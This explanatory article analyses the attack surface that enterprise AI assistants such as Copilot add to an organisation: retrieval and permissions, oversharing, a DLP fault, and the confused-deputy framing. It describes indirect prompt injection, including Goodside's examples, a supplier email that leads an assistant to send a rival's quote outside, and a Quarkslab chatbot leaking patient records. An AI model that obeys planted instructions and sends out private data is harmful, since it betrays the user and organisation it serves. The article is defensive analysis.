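# The attack surface that AI assistants add to an organisation

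## How an AI assistant is connected to an organisation's data

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests using an organisation's own data. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When an employee types a question in ordinary language, the assistant searches the mail, documents, calendars and chats that the employee has permission to open, then writes an answer. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside Word, PowerPoint and Microsoft's other office programs.

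The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual definition of a system's *attack surface*: the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter it, cause an effect on it or extract data from it. For a web shop, those points include the login form and the payment page. An assistant's are harder to see because adding one may not create any new connection to the internet. Text already arrives from outside in suppliers' emails and shared documents, but now it also reaches a program that can search the company's files and, in some products, act on them.

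Surveys differ widely on how many organisations use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of US businesses using AI in any business function at 19.8% in the spring. The share was 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October, according to the table of the Bureau's results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% over six surveys for firms with 250 or more employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI.

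We can't tell from these numbers whether the AI can read the company's email. The Census question covered machine learning and voice recognition as well as assistants. A Goldman Sachs survey is more useful here, though its respondents were graduates of the bank's own training programme for small businesses, not a random sample. Of the owners who used AI, 54% used features built into existing software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and 18% used agents, according to *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, a news agency report in The Tribune from October 2026.

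### One request, from question to answer

A buyer in a purchasing department might ask an AI assistant to "summarise this week's mail from suppliers". Microsoft documents the steps Copilot takes to process such a request, and other assistants need broadly the same steps.

Before the request reaches the model, Copilot looks for relevant material, a stage that Microsoft calls grounding. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the customer's data in Microsoft 365. The permission check happens at this stage. Copilot has the same access as the signed-in user, so it can find the buyer's own mail and the files that colleagues have shared with her, but not material she has no access to. If her employer requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, or only allows company-managed devices, those rules also apply to Copilot. This kind of access, which the assistant has because the user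 it is serving has it, is called delegated permission.

The next step is retrieval, which searches the organisation's content and picks the best matches. Microsoft's Copilot combines keyword search, which matches the words themselves, with a semantic index, which matches meanings. The index stores content as vectors (lists of numbers), with passages of similar meaning close together, and a search returns the content nearest to the request. A search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor can therefore find a message that contains "amazed" but not "praise".

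The organisation-wide part of this index covers text files on SharePoint, Microsoft's shared file store, including files that the buyer has no right to see, but the permission rules filter the results for each user. Each user's mail has a separate index, which Microsoft says does not support shared mailboxes, so the semantic index will not cover any messages that the suppliers send to a shared accounts address.

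Neither method measures whether a text is trustworthy. A message ranks highly because it resembles the request, so its author can raise its rank by choosing the wording. The permission check doesn't filter out untrustworthy messages either, because the buyer is allowed to read everything in her inbox, including mail from strangers.

Copilot then adds the retrieved passages to the request. It also adds what Microsoft calls the user's working context, such as the meeting she is in, earlier mail on the subject, or last week's chats. An assistant's developer normally includes standing instructions on tone, format and what to refuse. Together, these make up the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. For the buyer's six-word request, the context might include the developer's instructions, a chat between two colleagues about how far to push on price, and paragraphs written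 by a dozen outside companies.

The model generates an answer from the context. It only takes in text and produces text; the software around it handles everything else, including access to mail and files. Copilot consults Graph and the index again to process the answer, then returns it to the app with any commands for the app to carry out. The app displays the result, and Copilot stores the exchange in the buyer's chat history. Displaying the answer can also affect security, because an app that shows links or loads images may contact outside servers when it does so.

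### Tools, connectors and credentials

If the buyer adds "and ask the late ones for a new delivery date", the model has to send mail as well as write a summary, and for that it needs a tool. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, along with a description of what the function does and which details it requires. The model calls a tool by writing a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in the details, such as the address and body of an email. The software reads that text, sends the mail and adds the outcome to the context. The model then either calls another tool or gives its final answer. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a shift from retrieving information to completing tasks of several steps with no person in between.

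An agent is an assistant that also takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or changing records. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses the word more broadly, for any language model system with tools, even one that can only look things up. His usage has some merit, because looking things up and acting are hard to separate. The agent that Rall and colleagues built for their tests could only query an internal knowledge base and fetch web pages. Fetching a page does not change any records, but it sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry data.

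Few companies keep everything in one vendor's products. A connector links the assistant to another system, such as a sales database or a ticketing tool, so it can read from that system or act in it. Some connectors copy content in advance. Microsoft's connectors, for example, bring outside data into Graph, where Copilot indexes it and keeps the original access controls. Others query the outside system at the time of the request.

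An AI assistant needs proof that it is authorised to access an organisation's data, and this is often an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets a user approve a program's access to an account once. The program then receives a token, a string of characters that it presents instead of the user's password. The token usually allows only certain kinds of access and expires after a time.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. A developer can write one MCP server for the sales database, and any assistant that supports the protocol can list and call its tools. Willison objects to this convenience because users combine tools from different sources, some of which reach private data while others bring in text from strangers. What a server returns also enters the model's context. *IPI-proxy*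 (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) lists MCP outputs, web pages and corporate file shares as material that enters the same context as the instructions.

Delegated permission covers only what the buyer herself can reach. An agent that matches invoices at two in the morning cannot rely on a buyer's permission, so it needs a standing credential: a key, token or service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person) that works whether or not a user is present. In practice the two kinds of access overlap. Under OAuth, a program may also hold a longer-lived token that lets it renew its access without asking the user again, so an approval that an employee gave in March can still be in force in October, after she has forgotten it.

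### Instructions and data in one sequence

The material in the buyer's context comes from different authors. A careful human assistant would take instructions from her employer and treat the suppliers' letters only as information. A language model has no mechanism that enforces this separation.

The reason lies in how the model works. Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

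P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The formula has no input for who wrote each token. Developers place markers in the sequence to show where the user's request begins or where a retrieved document ends, but the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them as further evidence about what should follow. Training gives this evidence a strong influence on the output, but the model can still produce text that goes against it.

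*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. He notes that some developers train models to prioritise genuine instructions, and others label the data as data. He thinks these methods reduce the risk without removing it, because the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. He bases this on the design of current models and presents it as a strong likelihood, which seems right, since nobody has proved that future designs cannot do better.

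Ordinary business mail makes it difficult to have the model ignore every instruction in retrieved content. If a supplier writes "please confirm the revised price by Friday", a useful summary has to report that request, so the model must recognise it without acting on it. If the buyer tells an agent to deal with her routine mail, its job includes carrying out some of the suppliers' requests. Willison observes that these models are useful because they follow instructions in content.

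### Prompt injection

Attacks on this weakness have been called prompt injection since September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples in which a text submitted for translation led GPT-3, then OpenAI's model, to abandon the translation and print a sentence the submitter had chosen. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Developers at the time were building products by joining a fixed instruction and a user's text into one string, which reminded him of SQL injection, a much older flaw in websites.

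Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, the visitor can enter SQL in place of a name and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command, with a placeholder for the input, separately from the input itself, so the database never treats the input as a command.

Willison hoped language models could be fixed the same way, with separate channels for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model accepted an instruction and an input as separate fields, but attacks through the input field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note to his post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C reached much the same view more than two years later. He warns that engineers who know SQL injection well tend to expect a complete fix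 here too.

Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance distinguishes this from indirect injection, in which the instructions are in something the model reads. Direct injection is usually the lesser concern for an internal assistant with delegated permission, because an employee who gets the assistant to break its rules can still reach only what her own account can open. It is a greater concern for a public chatbot, which may hold operational details that customers should never see.

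Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an assistant later reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, they write, people had assumed that a model's attacker would also be its user. They showed that an attacker with no access to the system could place text where retrieval was likely to find it, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built around GPT-4. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The paper also describes an office assistant that reads incoming mail, has access to personal data and can send mail, though in early 2023 they could present this only as a possibility.

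David C illustrates indirect prompt injection with recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text addressed to the model in their CV. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, but the software reads the CV with the recruiter's authority, so David C classes this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to misuse it.

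Many people use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any trick that makes a chatbot produce something embarrassing. Willison calls that jailbreaking and keeps the terms separate because developers who confuse them tend to decide that the problem belongs to the model's maker and doesn't involve their own application, which has access to a company's mail.

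## What an assistant exposes to the employees who use it

An AI assistant can reveal a company's secrets to its own staff without any prompt injection. The usual cause is oversharing, or giving more people access to a file than its owner intended. A permission check can't catch this because it can't distinguish access granted by mistake from access granted on purpose.

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. In a September notice to the partner firms that install its products, Microsoft (2025) wrote that people lose trust when they come across confidential data by accident, and that IT departments often have to slow or pause the rollout as a result. Microsoft had a reason to stress the problem because the notice advertised training on its remedy, but it gains little by exaggerating how often customers pause its own product.

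### How files become overshared

Most oversharing begins when someone tries to save time. For example, a manager who sets up a SharePoint site for a short project may use its privacy setting to open it to everyone in the organisation, to avoid adding colleagues one by one. The site can remain for years after the project ends, and people may keep saving files there.

Default settings also contribute to oversharing. When an employee clicks "share", the software proposes an audience, and Microsoft lists a default of "everyone" among the causes. Employees also create organisation-wide links, which work for any colleague who has them. Such a link normally gives access only to people who open it, so it exposes less than a permission granted to all staff, but colleagues forward links and paste them into group chats.

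Groups are another cause. SharePoint has a built-in group, "Everyone except external users", which covers the whole workforce. Microsoft has observed that some employees prefer to share with large groups instead of named individuals. Smaller groups can also grow too large if nobody removes people who change jobs.

A file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, which inherits them from the site. If someone gives a file its own permissions, it no longer inherits changes to the site's permissions, so an administrator who later restricts the site may leave that file open.

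Missing sensitivity labels make all of these mistakes more serious. A sensitivity label marks a document or email as, for example, "Confidential", and a company can write policies based on it, such as one that keeps labelled files out of Copilot's answers. Those policies don't cover files that nobody has labelled.

Public bodies have this problem too. NHS England tells healthcare workers that HR records and other personal data in their Microsoft systems should be accessible only to people who need them.

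### A restructuring plan, before and after

Suppose an HR manager at a company of 2,000 people saves a restructuring plan on a site she believes only her team can open. Three years earlier, a colleague gave the all-staff group access to the site so everyone could read the holiday calendar. The plan lists the jobs that will end in February, including that of the buyer from the earlier example.

The buyer can already open the plan before the company switches on an assistant. But to find it, she would have to suspect that it existed, then locate the site or guess the right search terms. She has no reason to look for it, and nothing prompts the HR manager to check who can open it.

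Once the assistant is running, the buyer asks it to help write her first-quarter goals. A document about purchasing jobs in that quarter may well rank highly in retrieval, and since all staff have permission to read the site, the assistant adds the passage to the model's context, along with her job description and last year's goals. The model then suggests that she plan for a handover in February. The buyer has done nothing improper, and the software has worked as designed.

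A simple formula shows what has changed. If *n* employees can open the plan, and each has the same independent chance *p* of coming across it in a year, then:

P(at least one employee finds it) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *n* is 2,000 and, for illustration, *p* is 1 in 10,000 without an assistant, the chance that someone finds the plan is about 18%. If the assistant raises *p* to 1 in 100, discovery is almost certain, even though the permissions, and therefore *n*, are the same. Real employees don't have equal or independent chances. Someone in purchasing is more likely to ask a question that matches the plan, and whoever finds it will probably tell the others.

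### Microsoft's position and the friction argument

The buyer's story follows a comedy sketch that Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026. In the sketch, Copilot tells an employee named Brenda that her job ends in February, based on a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026, in Fortune) reported that security researchers see the same thing happen in real companies.

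Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they can already view. Brenda could not have used it to open a file she lacked permission to see, but putting "Don't Share" in a file's name does not restrict access to it. Microsoft also warns in its SharePoint guidance that employees may blame Copilot for exposing content that someone had already overshared.

Michael Bargury accepts that permissions work this way but thinks they were never enough by themselves. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells monitoring of AI agents. He told John that designers of enterprise permission systems had human users in mind and assumed enough friction would deter the overly curious. Agents don't get tired or frustrated, so that deterrent no longer works.

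The two positions are compatible, and EPC Group, a consultancy that sells permission clean-up, holds both. It says a company is exactly as exposed the day after it deploys Copilot as it was the day before, but the exposed files are easier to find. Its example is a salary workbook that someone shared with the all-staff group in 2021. Before Copilot, a colleague would have had to guess that the workbook existed.

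Long before Copilot, SharePoint's search box and other enterprise search tools had made badly shared files easier to find, but only for employees who were willing to search and had some idea what to look for. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* contrasts this with Copilot, where an ordinary work question can bring up content from an overshared site. Bargury's argument is therefore strongest for people like Brenda, who were not curious at all.

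The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. Bargury says Zenity has seen "many cases" in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. He gives no count and names no customer, and Zenity, which raised $125 million in August 2026, benefits when companies worry about this. An older press report, which Slashdot reposted in November 2024 as *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, describes customers who found after deployment that employees could read an executive's inbox. According to the report, this happened because companies had chosen "allow all" for systems such as HR software, since selecting individual users was too much trouble.

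The experts also disagree about what to do, and each recommends an approach that matches what they sell. Syskit, whose software manages Microsoft 365 permissions, says correct permissions are the only way to guarantee a secure deployment. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole, according to People Matters, an HR news site that retold the Fortune article. He wants companies to assume that agents will find the data, and to detect this and react quickly. He has a reason beyond Zenity's business, which is that some agents work on the user's own computer and find data that nobody explicitly gave them access to. SharePoint's permissions don't protect a copy of the restructuring plan in a downloads folder, for example.

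### How much data is overshared

The available figures only indirectly indicate what share of a typical company's files is open to too many people. Orchestry, another seller of Microsoft 365 management software, says that only 13% of administrators could accurately describe how one SharePoint sharing default passes from one level to the next. If that is representative, many companies have looser permissions than they think, though the figure measures what administrators understand rather than how many files are exposed.

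EPC Group estimates that a clean-up takes four to six weeks for a limited group of users, eight to sixteen weeks for a whole organisation, and six months where people have shared many individual files with all staff. Microsoft is more optimistic, telling partners in a notice that controlling oversharing sometimes allows a full deployment in two to four weeks. Each estimate suits the company's commercial interest, since EPC Group earns money from long projects and Microsoft from quick deployments.

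John cites Microsoft's own data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents. That figure shows how widely agents have spread but doesn't measure how many of them can reach a file they shouldn't. The best measurement for a particular company is probably its own. Microsoft advises administrators to identify sites with potentially overshared content before they enable Copilot.

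### The confidential-mail fault of early 2026

A company can also stop Copilot from using material that the user is allowed to read. It does this with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that blocks certain uses of sensitive data. One such rule prevents Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". In early 2026, this rule failed for some emails.

Microsoft told customers about the fault on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324. According to the advisory text quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other mail folders did not appear to be affected.

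It is unclear when the fault began. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it on 21 January. The Stack, a technology news site that saw Microsoft's alerts, reports that Microsoft later dated the fault from 21 January but did not make clear whether that was the day of the first reports or the day an update broke the policy. The fault lasted almost two weeks before Microsoft logged it, and possibly longer if 21 January was only the day of the first reports.

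Microsoft began deploying a repair within three hours of logging the problem, but was still rolling it out on 10 February. On 18 February it was contacting some affected users, and on 19 February it was still waiting for the repair to reach the remaining systems. It expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. It later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

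The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", without mentioning that a security policy had failed. In The Stack's view, this bland wording is why hardly anyone noticed the fault until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

TechInformed found that public copies of the incident notice did not disclose how many customers or emails were involved, or when the defect entered the code. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* reports that Microsoft classed the incident as an "advisory", which usually means a limited effect. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that Copilot could read whole threads in the two folders, including messages from other people.

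Microsoft told The Stack that the fault did not give anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. Nobody learned of a layoff this way, as Brenda did. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept because the policy meant to keep this mail out of Copilot failed to do so for several weeks. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked outside organisations or across boundaries within them.

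The fault matters mainly because companies use labels as a second safeguard where permissions are too broad. Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at Amazon's cloud business, told The Stack that many executives believe they have met their duty of care once they apply a label. He thinks the incident shows that a customer's security depends on the provider's latest code. Tony Redmond, who runs the Office 365 for IT Pros book series, drew the milder conclusion that labels and DLP policies are still worth having and that a bug stopped them from working.

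Office365ITPros tested the rule after the repair by sending a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity. The rule protected the message's text, but the reply confirmed that a confidential message existed. This confirmation is harmless when the user wrote the message, but an employee asking about job cuts might learn a lot from the same reply.

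### Dishonest employees and stolen accounts

Brenda's question was innocent, but an employee looking for information to sell could use the same search. John notes that searching a company's files could take an average employee many hours, and that the effort alone often kept sensitive information safe. With an assistant, a dishonest employee can ask about a subject without knowing any file names, and get a summary instead of opening documents one at a time.

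An intruder with a stolen account may benefit even more, because he knows almost nothing about the company at first. Once he signs in, the assistant answers his questions using everything the real employee can read, so he doesn't need to learn the company's abbreviations or find out who runs which project. He may also be able to read the employee's earlier chats with the assistant, which could contain summaries of useful documents.

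The assistant only saves the intruder time, since he could read the same mail and files without it. That matters most when the company would otherwise have locked the account before he found anything valuable. Bargury's cases involve employees, and we can't tell from them how often intruders work this way.

Audit logs help organisations investigate both kinds of misuse. According to *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Collab365's summary of Microsoft's guidance of 18 August 2026, Copilot's activity history consists of prompts, responses and the citations in those responses. Administrators can search this history in Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, and decide how long to keep it. Microsoft also logs prompts and responses in Copilot Chat.

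These records can reveal more than a list of opened files, because a prompt often shows what the person wanted. If the HR manager discovers that her restructuring plan was open to all staff, an administrator can search the stored responses for its title and find employees who received parts of it. But the administrator needs to know what to search for, because Copilot had permission to use the plan and the record will contain no refused request to raise suspicion. A citation identifies only a source that the answer named, so an investigator would have to check separately whether the logs show other files that the model received.

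Correcting the permissions on the plan does not remove the summary Copilot has already written. The buyer has read it, and it may still be in her chat history.

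## The confused deputy: how a trusted program misuses its authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about a lost billing file. The loss happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Nobody had broken into the program at fault, and it had no bug in the usual sense. The same can be true of an AI assistant that follows instructions planted by a supplier.

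### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into a form that a machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could also name a file, and the compiler would write debugging information there to help the customer find mistakes.

Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its staff changed the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

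The billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for the debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler's licence covered SYSX. The debugging information then replaced the billing records.

In the original story, the compiler had no reason to use the billing file and could access it only because the licence covered the whole directory. Some later versions make writing bills part of the compiler's job.

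Hardy considers several repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and some people were entitled to put files there. It could block writes to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. In his view the output code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

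He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the access of the customer who ran it, and it had the licence from Tymshare. The programmers intended the compiler to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's access to write the debugging information, but the compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which of the two it was using.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request for the billing file under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also held authority unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

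### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone authorised to enter. The operating system opened the billing file because the request came from the compiler, regardless of who had supplied the file's name.

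Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone. A customer who wanted debugging information would pass the compiler a capability for the destination instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass, so the compiler would not need to check anything.

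Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two ways to copy a file on Unix. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names to look up itself, so the program needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the program the open connections. The program could do this job with only those two connections, although current systems still run `cat` with all of the user's access.

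Hardy had an interest in this remedy, since his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities and held a patent on some of its features. Miller and colleagues also favour capabilities, but they warn that holding separate ones doesn't guarantee safety. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still become a confused deputy. To avoid this, it has to track what each capability is for.

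### The same parts in an AI assistant

Suppose a supplier sends the buyer from the earlier examples an email with planted instructions, and her assistant follows them, finding a rival's quote in her mailbox and sending it to the supplier. The parts of this attack correspond roughly to those of Hardy's case, as follows.

| Tymshare | The buyer's company |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant |
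| The customer who named the billing file | The supplier who wrote the email |
| The file name he typed | The planted instructions |
| The licence to write in SYSX | The buyer's delegated permission |
| The operating system's check of the licence | The permission check on the buyer's mail |
| The billing file | The rival's quote |

The permission check works correctly in both cases. When the assistant opens the quote, the mail system can verify that the buyer may read it, but it can't tell whether her request or the supplier's text led the assistant to open it. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale writes that identity checks establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for it.

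This case differs from Hardy's in two ways. At Tymshare, the customer who ran the compiler also named the file, whereas here the buyer runs the assistant and the supplier directs it. The authority also comes from a different source. Hardy's compiler misused a licence that Tymshare had given it and the customer lacked, but an assistant with delegated permission misuses the access of the person it is serving. An agent with a standing credential is closer to the compiler, because it may hold access that its users don't have.

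### Why capabilities help only in part

Capabilities work well when a request specifies the objects it needs. If the buyer selects one attachment and asks for a summary, the software can give the assistant access to only that attachment. Instructions hidden in the attachment may spoil the summary, but they can't make the assistant open another file.

The request "Summarise my mail" doesn't identify particular messages. The software could pass the assistant a capability for the whole mailbox, but that would include the rival's quote, and the assistant would again have ambient authority over everything inside. If the request were narrower, such as "this week's mail from suppliers", ordinary software could limit the assistant's access by selecting messages by date and sender before the model reads any of them.

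Many useful requests don't allow this. If the buyer asks why the March delivery was late, the search may lead from an email to a contract to a chat about a customs form. Nobody can list those items in advance, because the model picks each one after reading the previous one, and by then it may have read something an outsider planted. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes the limit in general terms: capabilities address the classical form of the problem, in which someone calls a program once, but a program that works in several steps may hold several unrelated authorities at the same time.

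An outsider can also do harm without reaching any new object. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) summarises formal work by Rajani, Garg and Rezk on two such attacks. In a value attack, the adversary controls a value that a privileged program later writes to a protected place. In an attack through implicit influence, the adversary controls a condition that determines which write the program makes. For example, the buyer might give her assistant a capability for a single spreadsheet and ask it to enter each supplier's price and mark the best offer. A supplier's planted text could change the price the assistant enters for a rival, or which offer it marks, even though the assistant writes only to that spreadsheet.

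Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove, for a small formal programming language, that a system can prevent such attacks by labelling each value, and each condition on which the program branches, with the parties that influenced it. Before any write, the system checks these labels against the owner of the destination. Their results for capabilities alone hold only under extra restrictions on the program.

This kind of tracking would be hard to use with a language model, because once a supplier's email is in the context, it may influence everything the model writes. A strict check would then stop the assistant from making any changes to the buyer's spreadsheet, even the ones she asked for.

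### The NCSC's "inherently confusable deputy"

In his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C proposes that engineers treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, as they could have done at Tymshare with capabilities, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model, because it doesn't separate instructions from data. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

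When a model can call tools, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He also cites a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the buyer's assistant would lose access to her mailbox as soon as it read a supplier's email, because the supplier has no access to her mailbox. That would protect the rival's quote, but it would also stop the assistant from comparing the supplier's new price with last year's contract.

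The security firm Quarkslab is more optimistic about repairs because it regards the confused deputy as an authorisation flaw that developers should fix in the tool, whatever the model does. In a laboratory demonstration, it built a deliberately weak medical chatbot with a tool that returned the record of any patient whose number the model supplied. One patient could obtain another's record by asking for it. A stricter standing instruction stopped that request, but text planted in a document still produced the other patient's record. The planted text failed once the tool checked who was signed in and returned only that person's record.

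This fix works because a patient is never allowed to see another patient's record through the chatbot, so the tool can refuse such a request no matter who made it. But the buyer is allowed to read everything in her own mailbox, so the same check would approve the search for the rival's quote. Quarkslab's approach therefore suits agents that have more access than their users. It doesn't answer David C's argument when the assistant already has only the user's permissions.

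### Whether planted text counts as a request

A reasonable objection to calling the supplier's attack a confused deputy problem is that he never asked the assistant for anything. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Hardy's customer meets all four, but the buyer does not, because she is allowed to read the quote. The supplier lacks that privilege, but he emailed a person, and it is debatable whether this counts as a request to the assistant.

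*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two problems. It uses "confused deputy" for cases where a signed-in user gets an agent to reach something the user can't, such as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and only the agent can open the HR database. It classes planted text as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. An email that tells an assistant to send out all the customer data is therefore an attack, but a recipe that tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F is not, because following it serves the user's task.

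The usual fix for the salary problem is to make the agent act with the user's permissions. This does not stop planted instructions, because Copilot already works with the user's permissions and those are the ones the supplier wants to use. A company that uses one name for both problems might expect the fix to work for both.

The objection is weaker as an argument about the term itself. Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authorities from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority inappropriately. Their definition does not require the manipulator to call the program. In their analysis of the compiler, the problem arises because one party chooses the resource while the program uses authorisation from another party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds the same mismatch in indirect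 prompt injection, where the attacker is the effective initiator and the authority belongs to the user. Even the four-part definition fits if an email counts as a request that the assistant receives later.

One of Siu and colleagues' examples is hard to reconcile with their own formula for source authorisation. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website includes an instruction to use a particular payment method. They call this a violation, but their formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's task, as this purchase does. The example is troubling because an outsider chose the payment method and the assistant used the user's authority to spend from it, which is close to what happened with Hardy's billing file.

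### The reach condition

A company needs to know which outsiders could obtain which data. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority is useful here. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, through Alice. An assistant can give an outsider this kind of authority without anyone at the company having agreed to it.

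For an outsider *a* and an object *o*, such as an email or a file, the condition is that *a* can obtain *o* if all of the following hold in the same session:

- *a* can write something that the assistant reads.
- The assistant can read *o*.
- The assistant can write somewhere that *a* can read.

In symbols, where *s* is a session:

reach(a, o) = there is an s such that writes(a, s) and reads(s, o) and exit(s, a)

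"Can" here means that a path exists. The model may still ignore the planted text.

A session is a stretch of work that shares one context. If the assistant reads the supplier's email on Monday and opens the quote on Tuesday in a fresh context, the supplier's text can't direct the second task. This separation fails if the assistant stores notes from Monday and loads them on Tuesday. Siu and colleagues list such persistent memory among the places where an attacker can plant instructions, so sessions that share memory should count as one.

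The reach condition has the same three ingredients as what Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. In the order of the three lines above, they are exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an AI agent with all three.

The trifecta describes an agent as a whole, while the reach condition applies to one outsider and one object at a time. For example, if the assistant can send messages only to one courier company, it still has all three of Willison's features, but a supplier who can't read the courier's messages can't obtain anything through that route unless the courier helps him. The reach condition also makes it possible to count the paths.

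### Counting paths in an invented company

In a hypothetical company, an assistant reads mail from 500 outside senders and can open 40,000 internal items. If each sender's text can enter a session in which the assistant can open every item and reply to that sender, there are 500 × 40,000, or 20 million, paths by which an item could reach an outside sender.

| Arrangement | Senders with a path | Items within reach | Paths |
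|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 500 | 40,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Replies to only 20 of the senders | 20 | 40,000 | 800,000 |
| Session limited to 200 items | 500 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Both limits | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| No exit channel | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |

The session limit achieves this reduction only if the company's software chooses the 200 items before the model reads any outside text. If the model can choose any 200 items as it works, planted instructions could influence which ones it opens, and all 40,000 would remain accessible. The figure also covers just one session, and 200 sessions with no items in common would cover the whole collection.

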